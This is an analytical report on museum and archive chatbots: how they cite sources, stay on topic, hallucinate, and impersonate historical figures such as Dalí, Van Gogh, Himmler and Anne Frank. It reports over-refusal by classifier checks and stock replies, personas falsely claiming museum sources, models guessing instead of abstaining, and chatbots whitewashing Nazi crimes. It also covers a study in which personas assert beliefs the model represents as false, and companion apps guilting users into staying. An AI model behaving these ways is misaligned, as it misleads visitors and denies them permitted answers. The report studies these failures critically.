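When a model writes its own references, it produces them in the same way as the rest of its text, so it may give a real newspaper the wrong date. The chatbot for the Islam West Africa Collection, an online archive, avoids this problem. Its model writes the text and the citations are displayed separately, as ZMO's *IWAC chatbot* explains. Software that takes references directly from the database can't invent a document, but it can still attach a real one to a sentence it doesn't support, so someone has to open the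 link and read the document.

TRACE also records which smaller question led to each document, which search found it and why the model accepted it. This lets a historian see where a search went wrong, though Bian and colleagues have not yet tested whether it saves checking time. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann's system goes further by having the historian choose which retrieved passages to keep before any model analyses them. Few museum visitors would want to do this, but a public chatbot could still show the sentence it relied on next to the answer, with the date and page, so that visitors can check it in seconds.

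## Keeping a chatbot on its subject

A retrieval system will find the closest passages to any question, even one about football, so institutions need another way to decide whether the chatbot should answer. The four main methods, from loosest to strictest, are putting instructions in the system prompt, setting a minimum similarity score for retrieved passages, having a separate classifier screen each question, and restricting the chatbot to answers that people approved beforehand. Many chatbots combine two or more. Stricter methods block more off-topic questions but usually cause more false refusals, and in the two Copenhagen cases below, the refusals were what annoyed people.

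### Instructions in the system prompt

The simplest method is to write a few sentences in the system prompt telling the chatbot that it is a guide to the collection, should answer from the supplied material and should politely decline anything else. This is enough for most visitors who stray off the subject by accident. But nothing in the software enforces the instructions. The model processes them along with the rest of the conversation and continues with whatever text is most likely, which is why *If These Walls Could Talk* compares the method to nudging.

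The Workers Museum in Copenhagen tested such instructions on its mannequins of striking workers. *Using a Large Language Model as Design Material* (Engstrøm and Løvlie, 2025) describes three personas, all built on ChatGPT and given the museum's background material on the Danish labour movement. Their instructions differed for questions that the material didn't answer. Lars had to give a fixed reply, saying that he knew nothing about that and would prefer a question about his own interests. Jørgen had to steer the conversation to a related subject that the material did cover. Erik had no rule for such questions.

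Ten people tried the chatbots. Eight were aged 12 to 28 and came from the researchers' own networks, and two worked in the museum's education team. The participants spoke to the mannequins while a researcher typed their questions into ChatGPT, which read its replies aloud. Across 108 questions, Engstrøm and Løvlie found no factual errors and 10 departures from the instructions.

In several of these sessions, a persona said that its information came from the museum's sources when the sources did not contain it. Engstrøm and Løvlie don't count this as a factual error, presumably because what the persona said about the period was accurate. But the claim about the sources is still false, and it gives the museum's authority to something nobody there wrote.

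Finding no factual errors is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the true error rate were nearly 3%, a test of 108 questions would still show no errors about one time in twenty. Many of the questions were also about feelings, food and pets, which leave little room for factual error.

Most of the testers preferred Erik, whose replies were more expressive. The two educators also much preferred Erik, although they had worried about misinformation before they began. Lars's stock reply frustrated them as quickly as it did the teenagers. Unfortunately, Engstrøm and Løvlie say very little about how people responded to Jørgen, even though redirection is the obvious compromise between the other two approaches.

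Because people kept asking personal questions, the researchers ran a second round, testing two new personas with three 14-year-old girls. They gave Mads a historical novel, Martin Andersen Nexø's *Pelle the Conqueror*, and told him to answer from the life of its hero. They gave Jens factual articles about the period. When one girl asked both about their childhoods, Jens described poverty and cramped flats, while Mads said he had grown up in Sweden with his father, Lasse, after his mother died. She preferred Mads because he seemed more human. But the girls generally couldn't say how the two differed, apparently because Jens kept inventing a family life that wasn't in his articles. The chatbots departed from their instructions on 5 of the 38 questions.

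That is 13%, against 9% in the first round, but the numbers are too small for the difference to mean anything. The total of 10 also doesn't show which persona followed its instructions best, because Erik had fewer to break. All thirteen testers knew they were in a test. They said which persona they liked, but nobody measured what they learned from it, and a persona that invents freely may well be the most enjoyable to talk to. The study is good evidence that a prompt alone doesn't keep a model to its sources, but much weaker evidence of how often a chatbot in a finished exhibit would stray from them.

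### A minimum score for retrieved passages

The second method uses the similarity scores that retrieval has already computed. If no passage scores above a chosen minimum, the software declines the question without calling the model. In the earlier example with three-number embeddings, a question about Roman jewellery scored 0.96 against a gold earring and 0.48 against a Roman road. With a minimum of 0.6, the software would keep the earring and drop the road. In a museum with no jewellery, the road would be the best match, and the chatbot would decline the question.

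A minimum passage score can turn away off-topic questions only if it is an absolute number. The European Parliament's Archibot drops any passage that scores less than 40% of the top score. This removes poor passages but can never turn away a question, because the top passage always meets the minimum.

A minimum similarity score blocks questions whose subject is far from everything in the knowledge base, and checking it takes very little computation. It fails because similar wording is a poor guide to what a person wants. "Write a love poem about Roman earrings" will score well, while "Is there anything here my gran would have worn?" may score badly, although a curator would gladly answer it. A follow-up such as "And who made it?" barely indicates its subject, so the software must add context from the earlier conversation before it searches. Embedding models also give different scores to unrelated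 texts, so staff who change the model have to choose the minimum again.

The Artistic Chatbot in Warsaw set no minimum for how closely a passage had to match a question, so its records show what people ask when no question is turned away. Kucia, Grabek and colleagues built it as an artificial curator for an exhibition marking 15 years of the Faculty of Media Art at the city's Academy of Fine Arts, and they describe it in *How to Make Museums More Interactive?* (2025). Visitors said "Hello" or "I have a question" in Polish into a microphone hanging from the ceiling, then asked whatever they liked. For every question, whatever the subject, the software searched 11,596 passages from 226 documents, took the 20 closest, had a second model rank them again and sent the best three to GPT-4o mini.

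Visitors asked the chatbot 727 questions in a month. Kucia and colleagues used an LLM to rate the questions and replies. It classified 142 questions (19.5%) as on topic and 440 replies (60.5%) as relevant to the exhibition. Since only 142 questions were on topic, the chatbot must have answered at least 298 off-topic questions with information about the exhibition.

Kucia and colleagues count this as a strength, because the retrieved passages kept bringing the conversation back to the art. Jørgen had instructions to do roughly the same. But a visitor who asked about tomorrow's weather and heard about the faculty's history might be less satisfied.

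The 60.5% figure also looks generous. The same LLM scored the replies from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (very relevant), and 441 of them scored 2 or more. That nearly matches the 440 replies counted as relevant, so "relevant" seems to have meant any score above the lowest. Only 235 replies, or 32%, scored 4 or 5. Kucia and colleagues don't report comparing the LLM's ratings with a person's.

Nearly a third of the questions (230) reached the system incomplete because the software treated any pause as the end of the question. Most needed only a small repair, averaging 3.4 characters. But a filter would have scored the incomplete version, and a fragment like "Who made the" contains very little information to score. Adding a minimum score to this installation would have made it wrongly refuse some questions because of microphone problems. Kucia and colleagues suggest replacing the trigger phrases with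 a button.

### A separate check on each question

The third method puts a classifier in front of the chatbot. This program, often a second LLM, sorts questions into those to answer and those to refuse. Because it reads the question instead of comparing lists of numbers, it can recognise the love poem as a request for a poem. It can also interpret "And who made it?" if it receives the earlier messages. However, it adds cost and delay, and it misclassifies some questions. Whoever writes its instructions also has to define what counts as relevant, which is difficult when the chatbot is playing a person.

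The National Gallery of Denmark used such a check for its simulation of the sculptor Anne Marie Carl-Nielsen, which ran from August to December 2024. Three students at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) built it, and DTU Compute's *DTU students develop voice-controlled chatbot for art exhibition* (2024) explains the design. The students split the source material into passages of three to five sentences. For each passage, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a short summary and five questions that the passage would answer. The software could then compare a visitor's question with the generated questions, which tend to resemble it more than a diary entry does.

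GPT-4o received up to six passages, a description of the role, the last two to six messages and the visitor's question. It first classified the question as relevant or irrelevant. If the question was relevant, GPT-4o wrote the answer; otherwise the visitor got a prewritten message.

The students compared five versions of the instructions for this check on 20 relevant and 10 irrelevant questions and kept the most accurate. DTU Compute doesn't give the winning score, but even a perfect score on so few questions would prove little. A check that wrongly refuses 14% of relevant questions has about a one in twenty chance of accepting all 20, and one that misses 26% of irrelevant questions has about the same chance of catching all 10. Choosing the best of five versions on the same 30 questions also tends to inflate the winner's score.

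*If These Walls Could Talk* reports that the critic who called the chatbot's answers bland complained specifically that it couldn't say what Carl-Nielsen loved or hated, whether she was bourgeois, or what she thought of her contemporaries. The museum had printed cards with questions that the chatbot could answer, and Løvlie found that this made the experience feel like browsing a page of frequently asked questions. Letters and diaries are a natural place to find a person's loves and hates, so the answers may well have been in the material. But they would have been scattered over many letters, and a search for a few short passages is bad at collecting them.

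Løvlie attributes the chatbot's limits to RAG, which he says restricted it to curated sources. The students' description points instead to the GPT-4o check, which produced the ready-made refusals. Retrieval alone does not make a chatbot refuse questions, as the Warsaw chatbot shows. The answers that passed the check were dull, possibly because of the retrieved passages, the role description or GPT-4o's usual style, but nobody has published the conversation records needed to identify the cause. The distinction between retrieval and the check matters to other museums because they can loosen a check without giving up their sources.

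The exhibition's curator, Bierlich (2026), describes a different aim in *At genindskrive billedhuggeren Anne Marie Carl-Nielsen* ("Writing the sculptor Anne Marie Carl-Nielsen back in"). The purpose, Bierlich says, was to find out whether dialogue could open up an archive of letters that museums normally present as a finished story, and never to simulate a historical person or create an illusion of presence. Visitors were supposed to encounter doubts, contradictions and gaps in the material. On this view, visitors can learn something about the archive when the chatbot refuses to answer.

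This is partly right, but a stock message leaves visitors unsure whether the letters lack an answer, the search missed the right letter or the check misclassified the question. The installation also encouraged the expectation that Bierlich disowns. The museum's announcement, reprinted in Artdaily's *National Gallery of Denmark to open "Against All Odds"*, offered a conversation with "a digital avatar" of the sculptor. The students' prompt told GPT-4o to play a deceased artist, and an actor recorded nearly an hour of speech for the voice. The announcement also described the chatbot as specially trained on historical sources, but DTU Compute says the students could not train GPT-4o and instead supplied the sources through retrieval. Bierlich doesn't report how many people used the chatbot or how many questions it refused.

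Another reviewer, the art historian Alice Price, was kinder. She thought the chatbot suggested ways to re-engage with an artist eclipsed in the historical record, but felt that the exhibition's technology as a whole didn't necessarily deepen visitors' knowledge.

How well a check works in practice also depends on what people ask. Suppose the Warsaw exhibition had used one that wrongly refused 5% of on-topic questions and missed 10% of off-topic ones. Both rates are invented, but they would be respectable for a noisy room. Of the 142 on-topic questions, the chatbot would answer 142 × 0.95 = 134.9. Of the 585 off-topic questions, it would answer 585 × 0.10 = 58.5. The off-topic share of everything it answered would be:

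58.5 / (134.9 + 58.5) = 58.5 / 193.4 ≈ 30%

A check that catches nine out of ten stray questions would still leave nearly a third of the answered questions off topic, because so many of the questions asked were stray. The table compares this with the same check's results where the mix is reversed, such as on a search page used mainly by researchers.

| Questions asked | Answered, on topic | Answered, off topic | Off-topic share of answered questions | Share of all questions refused |
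| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 142 on topic, 585 off topic (Warsaw) | 134.9 | 58.5 | 30% | 73% |
| 585 on topic, 142 off topic (reversed) | 555.8 | 14.2 | 2.5% | 22% |

Cutting Warsaw's 30% to 5% would require a check that misses only about 1.2% of off-topic questions. A check that strict would probably refuse many more on-topic ones. Even the original version would turn away almost three questions in four, which is a poor fit for an exhibit meant to get people talking.

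The calculation treats all off-topic answers alike, so recommending a lunch place counts the same as joking about a massacre. Staff can have the check sort questions into more than two groups, so that the chatbot answers harmless small talk with a friendly sentence and refuses only the risky subjects. A museum should also test the check on questions its own visitors have asked, since error rates measured elsewhere may not apply.

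### Answers approved in advance

In the strictest systems, people record or approve every answer beforehand, and the software only chooses among them when a visitor asks a question.

The best-known example is Dimensions in Testimony, a project of the USC Shoah Foundation in Los Angeles, which collects testimony from survivors of genocide. Survivors of the Holocaust and witnesses to other atrocities each answered hundreds of questions on camera over several days, and many answered more than a thousand. Museums show the recordings as a life-size video image. When a visitor asks a question aloud, software compares it with the questions each clip is known to answer and plays the closest match. If no clip matches well enough, the software plays one recorded for that purpose, in which the survivor asks for a different question.

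This rules out hallucination in the survivor's words, because the survivor said all of them. A visitor also cannot talk the system into denying the Holocaust, because no such clip exists. But the system can still play the wrong clip. Someone might ask whether a survivor ever saw her brother again and get a clip about the last time she saw her father. The visitor could leave with a false belief about the brother, even though everything in the clip was true.

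The system's other weakness is that it can't answer questions no interviewer thought to ask, or discuss anything that happened after the filming. The only remedy is to film again, which is impossible once the survivor has died. Few institutions could afford a week of filming for every subject in their collections. A memorial has good reason to accept these limits, because inventing a survivor's words would do far more harm than asking a visitor to try another question.

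The National Gallery of Denmark is now taking a similarly strict approach to a visitor guide due in 2027. According to *AI in our new visitor guide?* by Smith, the museum's head of digital, people will write about 1,500 extended artwork labels in Danish and translate them into English. AI will only translate the texts into French, Italian, German and Swedish and read them aloud, with staff maintaining lists of difficult terms and pronunciations. Smith doesn't present this as a reaction to the Carl-Nielsen chatbot. The guide won't hold conversations, so visitors can't lead it off its subject. A label could still be mistranslated, but staff can find the error and fix it once for everybody.

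Ask Mona describes the content behind the Met's talking sculptures as approved, which could mean approved sentences or approved facts that a model puts into new words each time. Only approved sentences would make an invented detail impossible, so a museum buying such a system should ask the supplier which it is getting.

### Løvlie's dilemma and critical play

Løvlie concludes from the two Copenhagen chatbots that LLMs cannot be trusted to tell the truth, and that the measures that make them more reliable may ruin the lifelike conversation that made them attractive. He doesn't blame the engineers of the Carl-Nielsen chatbot, whose methods he considers state of the art. If he is right, better engineering of the same kind won't help.

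Løvlie's solution is to use chatbots where factual truth matters less. An openly fictional character can answer a question about his favourite dish without misinforming anyone. Løvlie uses the game scholar Mary Flanagan's term "critical play" for the broader approach, which is to create playful encounters that provoke visitors into questioning what they hear.

His students' design for the National Museum of Denmark is the best example. A visitor chooses a rune, and a Viking sorceress recites a prophecy in verse, which the visitor can take home on a postcard. The prophecy is almost certainly false, but nobody could accuse the museum of spreading misinformation. The model only has to imitate a style of verse, which LLMs do well.

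Løvlie then discusses characters who are meant to be unreliable. Baron Münchhausen could tell his tall stories at the museum devoted to him. At the Workers Museum, the striker could appear alongside a factory owner, a police officer and a women's rights activist, each with a different version of the strike. His most extreme option is satire, such as a science museum's chatbot that plays an oil lobbyist so that visitors learn to recognise the rhetoric.

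The less fantastic characters still talk about the real past, so they can get it wrong. Pelle the Conqueror is fictional, but he could misinform a school class about wages, housing and hunger in nineteenth-century Denmark. Løvlie accepts that the need for safeguards grows as a conversation moves closer to historical reality. The sorceress avoids this problem because nobody needs facts from her. For the same reason, she can't teach visitors much about the Vikings beyond their poetry and rituals, and most history museums want a character to do more than that.

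Visitors may also fail to distinguish fiction from history. The girls in the second round at the Workers Museum couldn't say how a persona based on a novel differed from one based on factual articles. In another of Løvlie's studies, art museum visitors used a system that supposedly detected their emotions, and many trusted its analysis over their own memory of what they had felt. People who trust a machine that much may believe what it says even when a sign describes the character as invented.

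Staying in character is another restriction that models break. Løvlie argues that it is easier to achieve than truthfulness and that lapses matter less. If the character Pelle says he loves sushi, this embarrasses the museum less than an official guide saying that Danish workers ate it. The argument seems right for the sushi example but is less convincing for a factory owner character, who might invent a statistic about child labour that sounds in character.

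Museums and their funders may also be unwilling to risk giving offence. Løvlie notes that museums depend on public authorities and wealthy donors at a time of growing public hostility to AI. He thinks the risk is worth taking, partly because a museum is a good place to learn to distrust a fluent machine.

The evidence for this dilemma comes from two chatbots that each used one blunt stock sentence to refuse every question they couldn't answer. A better refusal would also offer related information. When asked about his pets, Lars could have said that no pets appear in the museum's sources, and then described the one-room flats where a striker's family would have had to keep a dog. This answer would stay within the sources and give the visitor something to reply to. Nobody has yet compared such refusals with Erik's free invention, so it is too early to conclude that a chatbot can't be both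 reliable and lively.

### How often models guess

The other half of the dilemma is that LLMs can't be trusted to tell the truth, but this increasingly depends on which LLM a museum uses. Løvlie supports the claim with the 2022 study of GPT-3 that included the broken mirror. The best model in that study answered 58% of 817 questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. A more useful measure for museums is how a current model responds to questions it can't answer correctly.

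Since November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has measured how often models give right and wrong answers to difficult questions. Its first set contained 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and all but three of the models tested at that time were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that tests with no penalty for wrong answers encourage companies to train models to attempt every question.

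Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version from October 2026, defines a "hallucination rate" as follows:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, so it shows how often the model guesses wrongly when it should have abstained. The lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their maximum effort setting.

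Suppose two models can correctly answer the same 60 questions out of 100. If the first gives wrong answers to 59% of the other 40, it makes about 24 errors, while a second that does so for 11% makes about 4 and leaves nearly all the rest unanswered. A visitor who asked only the 60 easy questions would not notice the difference.

How much a model knows has little to do with how readily it guesses. GPT-6.2 Astra answered more of the test's questions correctly than any other model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but it still guessed at most of what it didn't know. A model can also be both knowledgeable and cautious. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Carbon had the best overall score on the test, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. The hallucination rate alone is a bad way to choose a model, because a model that declined every question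 would score a perfect 0%.

Rates can change a lot from one model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. The rise from 51% to the later 59% doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse, because the October version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy.

In these tests, a model answers factual questions from memory, without a museum's passages or system prompt, so 59% does not measure the error rate of a museum chatbot. The tests are most relevant when the museum's material doesn't contain the answer, as when the testers asked Lars whether he had pets. A museum that relies on the system prompt alone then depends heavily on how readily the model declines to answer instead of guessing. If the model tends to guess, the museum has a greater need for a separate check, though the check also causes false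 refusals.

Museums can't always pick the most cautious model. In late October Google was offering Carbon only to selected users, and many institutions choose a small, cheap model, as London Museum did for Clio. The published rates for the largest models at their highest settings are a poor guide to how often a small one will guess, so a museum has to test its model with its own questions.

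## Speaking as a historical person

A character chatbot needs a personality as well as facts. Its makers usually build one from the person's letters and other writings, examples of how they talked, a system prompt describing the person and, for spoken exhibits, a voice. Each of these can misrepresent the person.

### Building the character

The system prompt normally covers who the person is, when they are living, how they speak and what they can't know. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses prompts like this for ten historical figures and five invented types. Its Charles Darwin lives in 1882, accepts natural selection and has never heard of DNA. Choosing the year matters because people change their minds. Without a date, the model may present a painter as holding his views at 30 and his views at 70 at the same time.

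The model receives letters and other writings in the prompt or through retrieval. Although these are the person's own words, they are less safe to use than they seem because people write letters for a particular reader. Most of Van Gogh's surviving letters went to his brother Theo, who supported him financially, and he may have described his life differently to other people. Memoirs are even less reliable if the writer, like Salvador Dalí, was creating a legend about himself. Many museums also have to use translations, so the model imitates the translator's style.

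Examples of style can be a few exchanges in the prompt or hundreds used for further training, known as fine-tuning. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 300 questions and answers per persona, and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, write the answers in character. This was a sensible shortcut for an experiment, but a museum that did the same would be training its chatbot on another model's imitation of the person. Genuine quotations can mislead too, because people choose the memorable ones. A character built on them may talk in epigrams even when answering simple practical questions.

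A voice-cloning program learns the pitch, accent and rhythm of someone's speech from recordings, then reads any text aloud in that voice. Without good recordings, the makers have to hire an actor, as they did for Carl-Nielsen in Copenhagen, or invent a voice. Cloning can make a sentence the chatbot has just composed sound like an old interview, though it adds no facts about the person.

### Ask Dalí

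The Dalí Museum (2024) announced *Ask Dalí* the day before it opened on 11 April. The advertising agency Goodby Silverstein & Partners built it with OpenAI's GPT-4 and a voice model from ElevenLabs. The announcement describes the models as trained on Dalí's writings and archival audio. In Michigan Public's *An AI Salvador Dalí will answer any question*, the agency's technology director, Martin Pagh Ludvigsen, specifies that the voice came from interviews Dalí gave in English, while the writings, which the museum selected in translation, shaped the wording through prompts. GPT-4 had also learned about Dalí from the internet, so it could draw on what critics, fans and imitators had posted about him.

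Elliott King, a Dalí scholar who had no part in the exhibit, thought Dalí would have enjoyed it and found the voice more convincing than the museum's earlier attempts, but he was less impressed by the words. In a promotional video, a visitor asks why the clocks are melting, and the chatbot suggests picturing them as "a vast dream". King found this too vague and mundane for a man who in 1934 called them "the soft, extravagant, solitary paranoiac-critical Camembert of time and space". He also objected to the greeting "hi", since Dalí always said "Bonjour!", even when he was leaving. Ludvigsen later said the video showed only part of the answer, from an early version that had since improved.

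King added that Dalí kept changing his explanation of the clocks. In the 1950s he called them atomic, and in the 1960s he said they predicted DNA. A better chatbot could give two or three of these explanations with their dates instead of "a vast dream", which could describe almost any surrealist picture. The dated explanations would teach visitors something they can't see in the paintings.

By the time of the report, *Ask Dalí* had answered more than 3,000 questions, many of them about life, love and death. One reply called Dalí's marriage to Gala "an exquisite tapestry of love, beyond the binaries of mortal understanding". The word "binaries" sounds more like the 2020s than Dalí. A scholar can judge the style, but the sentence contains no factual claim to check. Ludvigsen could monitor the replies but not the visitors' specific questions, which made it harder to tell whether a reply had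 answered the question.

Wada (2026) interviewed staff at the museum for *Generative AI in Art Museum Interpretation*, and they said the aim was to reconstruct Dalí's public persona. This is more modest than recreating the man, and it suits an artist who performed for cameras for decades, though it would suit few others. An interviewee also described an outage after OpenAI changed the interface that outside software uses to reach its models. Even when a character still works after such a change, a new model with the same prompt may play it differently, so staff need to test it again.

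### Bonjour Vincent

The Musée d'Orsay placed its simulated Van Gogh on a screen at the end of an exhibition about the painter's last weeks in Auvers-sur-Oise. Its makers drew on about 900 of his letters, an unusually rich record, but the chatbot still made errors and had an odd tone.

Dawn (2023) reported that when a visitor asked about Van Gogh's ear, the chatbot replied "it seems you are mistaken" and "I only cut off a small part of my ear lobe." Accounts of the injury differ. In 2016, the researcher Bernadette Murphy published a drawing by Félix Rey, the doctor who treated him, which shows almost the whole ear missing. The chatbot therefore presented a disputed and probably wrong account as Van Gogh's own memory. A collection guide could have made the same error, but visitors might be more willing to doubt a guide than someone who appears to be describing his own injury.

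The chatbot also said that it had faced "mental health struggles" but had not moved to Auvers out of a desire to die. The claim about Auvers is reasonable, since Van Gogh went there to be nearer his brother and under a doctor's care. But "mental health struggles" is modern therapeutic language. In July 1890 he wrote that he had tried to express sadness and extreme loneliness in his paintings of wheatfields. His own words, which were available in his letters, are more accurate and more moving.

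Many visitors asked why Van Gogh killed himself. The developers guided the model towards messages of resilience instead of leaving it to work out an answer from his letters. They were right to step in, given the risk to vulnerable visitors, but the guidance makes Van Gogh give advice that he did not follow. Nobody knows exactly what he was thinking when he shot himself, so any first-person explanation would be invented, however carefully written. The museum could avoid both problems by having the chatbot step out of character when asked this, explain in the museum's voice what historians know, and tell the visitor where to find help.

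### Madame de Pompadour

Harvard Art Museums' experiment animates François Boucher's portrait of Madame de Pompadour, painted around 1750. It began as marketing. The museums had made admission free and wanted to reach people who don't normally visit.

Elie Ofek and Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School are working with the museums to compare a still image, an avatar that recites a script and an avatar that holds a conversation. They measure engagement and visits. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute (D^3), which helps fund the work, interviewed them for its *D^3 Associates Spotlight Series*. The scripted avatar is a useful comparison for safety as well as marketing, because if it attracts as many people as the conversational one, the museums can have curators approve every line without losing visitors.

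Ofek and De Freitas list three safeguards: content moderation, calibration of the avatar's tone, and strict alignment with the institution's values. They say these protect their partners' brands. None of these safeguards tests whether the avatar's statements are faithful to the historical Pompadour. Aligning her with the institution's values may even make her less faithful, since the official mistress of an absolute monarch did not share the values of a modern American university.

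*Harvard Art Museums Explores the Future of Audience Engagement*, by AKOOL, which supplied the avatar technology, adds that the museums deliberately made the use of AI visible. It also lists questions the project raised, including who decides what an artwork should say and whether people might take the avatar's words as the museums' own position. AKOOL doesn't say how the museums answered them.

It is also unclear how much the public has talked with Pompadour. According to a machine-written summary above Orfanidou's article, visitors talked with her and had mixed reactions. In the article itself, Orfanidou reported at the end of July 2026 that the museums had not yet released the finished campaign or the animation.

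### Apologetic Nazis in Historical Figures Chat

In January 2023, Sidhant Chadda, a software engineer in San Jose, launched Historical Figures Chat, an app that used GPT-3 to simulate 20,000 people. The Washington Post's *AI Chatbot Mimics Anyone in History* reports that the app's version of Heinrich Himmler, who directed the murder of Europe's Jews, said that "my actions went much further than I intended" and that he had come to regret them. The real Himmler told SS officers in Posen in October 1943 that the extermination was a glorious page in their history. The simulated Himmler apologised for the crime and denied having intended it.

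Zane Cooper, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, asked the app's Henry Ford about his antisemitism. The chatbot replied that the anti-Jewish articles Ford had published "were wrong and offensive, and I deeply regret them", according to The Forward's *Artificial intelligence chat app lets you talk to virtual high-ranking Nazis* (2023). It also attributed Ford's reputation as an antisemite to "a few isolated incidents", although his newspaper had run such articles for years.

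Ford did apologize, which makes his case more complicated than Himmler's. In 1927, during a libel case, he published a statement of regret that Louis Marshall, president of the American Jewish Committee, had written for him. Many historians doubt that he meant it, and in 1938 he accepted a medal from Nazi Germany. A good answer would have included these facts. The app's answer had a basis in the record, but it could still mislead a student because it left out the reasons to doubt the apology.

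Cooper told the Post that the app's historical figures all seemed to have hired "the same PR consultants", and he thought it should not be used in classrooms. He also got the app's version of Donald Trump's father, Fred, to describe playing beer pong with Senator Joe McCarthy. The app warned users at the start of each conversation that the content might be inaccurate, and Chadda regarded it as a rough draft of an educational tool. But it charged extra for some figures, including Hitler, which is hard to justify on educational grounds.

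### Whether models adopt their characters' beliefs

One explanation for the apologies is that companies train their models to be agreeable, which softens any character a model plays. The Forward reported that Chadda acknowledged the limitation when a Reddit user pointed out that GPT-3 flagged controversial content. If this explanation is right, a character should give up its offensive or outdated views fairly easily when a user objects.

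Sturgeon and colleagues tested something close to this in June 2026, mainly on Meta's model Llama 3.3 70B. For each persona, they generated 120 false statements that the person probably believed and another 120 false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. One of the statements Darwin probably believed was that a substance called the aether carries light.

They then used a probe, a small program that learns to tell true statements from false ones using the numbers inside the model. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Fine-tuning a model to play a persona raised the score of that persona's false beliefs by only 0.05. Prompting also changed the model's internal representation of truth very little. The model would assert that the aether exists while still representing the claim as false. A probe may detect how plausible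 a statement sounds rather than whether the model treats it as true, so the researchers also tested the model's behaviour.

In the behavioural test, the persona stated one of its beliefs and the researchers replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Fine-tuned personas stood by their false period beliefs only 14.2% of the time. Many backed down while still in character, so it would seem to a visitor that Darwin had changed his mind.

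This fits Historical Figures Chat fairly well. Cooper's question implied disapproval, and the Ford chatbot renounced the view he disapproved of. But agreeableness is not the whole explanation, because 64.9% of the time the same personas stood by period beliefs that are still considered true. If agreeableness were the only cause, they would have abandoned these beliefs as often as those now considered false. Whether the model treats the belief as true also seems to matter.

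The evidence is indirect in any case, because these personas were asked about the aether, a question of fact, and not about anything they might regret. A direct test would have versions of one model, with and without the training that makes it agreeable, play the same perpetrator, and would compare their replies with the person's recorded statements. For Historical Figures Chat, the app's own instructions or the many public apologies in the training text could also have contributed to the apologetic replies.

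In another result, personas that relied on a system prompt always answered questions about their identity in character, but an AI judge gave their broader opinions only 59 out of 100 for being in character. Fine-tuned personas scored 86.8. Claude models both judged the personas and wrote the fine-tuning answers, which may have favoured the fine-tuned personas. Even so, a curator who tests a character by asking its name, birthplace and profession could easily conclude that it works much better than it does.

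Deeper training makes characters more stubborn. Sturgeon and colleagues wrote a short description of each persona's voice and worldview, trained the model to answer accordingly, and then trained it further on reflections written in character. These personas defended their false beliefs 62.3% of the time and denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. Visitors might enjoy talking to a stubborn Darwin, but a Himmler trained in the same way might defend genocide to every visitor who objected.

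Training on harmful text could be worse. The study included models that had become broadly harmful after training on bad medical advice, an effect called emergent misalignment. Their internal representation of which statements are true shifted much more than that of any role-playing model, and statements denying or endorsing historical atrocities were among those that moved furthest towards "true". A supplier who trains a model on hateful material to make a villain more authentic can't assume that the training will affect only how the model plays that character.

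A museum chatbot that simulates a perpetrator whitewashes the crime if it softens the person's views, and produces new propaganda if it expresses them faithfully. A collection guide can avoid both problems by quoting what Himmler said in Posen, giving the date and explaining what was happening to the people he was talking about.

### Anne Frank chatbots

Softening does a different kind of damage when the character is a victim. In January 2025, Henrik Schönemann, a historian at Humboldt University in Berlin, tried an Anne Frank chatbot from SchoolAI, an American company that supplies schools. When he asked who was responsible for her death, the chatbot avoided blaming the Nazis and talked about learning from the past. Schönemann compared the product to grave-robbing.

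In October 1942, when she was thirteen, Anne Frank wrote in her diary that English radio was reporting that deported Jews were being gassed. The chatbot imitating her discussed the crime much less directly, and a pupil who hadn't read the diary could come away thinking that she had forgiven everyone or had never known about the killings.

Better answers to that one question would not solve the larger problem, which is that she left no account of the camps. The diary ends on 1 August 1944, three days before her arrest, and she died in Bergen-Belsen early the next year. Children want to know what happened to her in the camps and how she felt there, but anything the chatbot says about this in the first person is invented testimony from a murdered child. Other people who were there have testified, and a guide can quote them by name.

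### For and against simulating the dead

The best argument for these chatbots is that they could lead people to archives that few would otherwise read. Almost no visitor will read 900 letters, but many will ask a Van Gogh chatbot a question, and a good reply could lead them to the letter it came from. A marketing project like Harvard's is meant to do the same for people who find art history intimidating. Staff at the Dalí Museum told Wada that an emotional connection to the artist gives a visit more meaning.

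Supporters can also point out that museums have long used actors to speak as the dead, as novels and films often do. Nobody expects an actor playing Lincoln to use only Lincoln's words. Some people also left a record that suits conversation. Frederick Douglass published three autobiographies and spent decades giving speeches to win people over to his views. ISPR's *Meet Frederick Douglass, the hologram, at this Boston museum* (2025) reprints a description in which visitors engage "directly with the legacy of Frederick Douglass" by speaking or typing questions. A chatbot that helped more people encounter his arguments would serve a purpose he cared about.

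There is little evidence for these benefits beyond what museums and suppliers report. Wada interviewed eight museum professionals and no visitors. Classroom studies have begun to address the separate question of effects on learning.

Critics reasonably object to the comparison with actors. An actor usually works from a researched script, and can say "I don't know" or step out of the role when a child is upset. A novel has an author whom readers can hold responsible for an invented speech. A chatbot composes new statements for each visitor, usually without anyone at the museum reading them first. Douglass died in 1895, but if a visitor asks a chatbot playing him whom to vote for, the museum may end up issuing a political endorsement in his name.

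The dead can't consent to a chatbot speaking as them, and guesses about what they would have wanted are less conclusive than they seem. The case for presumed consent is strongest for Dalí, who cultivated his fame and loved new technology, but he also managed his image carefully and might have objected to "a vast dream". Survivors who recorded answers for Dimensions in Testimony agreed to take part and chose their own words. Anne Frank revised her diary because she hoped to publish a book after the war, but that doesn't suggest she wanted anyone else to write new entries.

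Engagement can also be a poor measure of success. De Freitas and Ofek told Harvard's D^3 that some AI companion apps make users feel guilty when they try to say goodbye, which keeps them talking longer. No museum is known to do this, but a museum that judges a character by how long its conversations last would reward the same behaviour.

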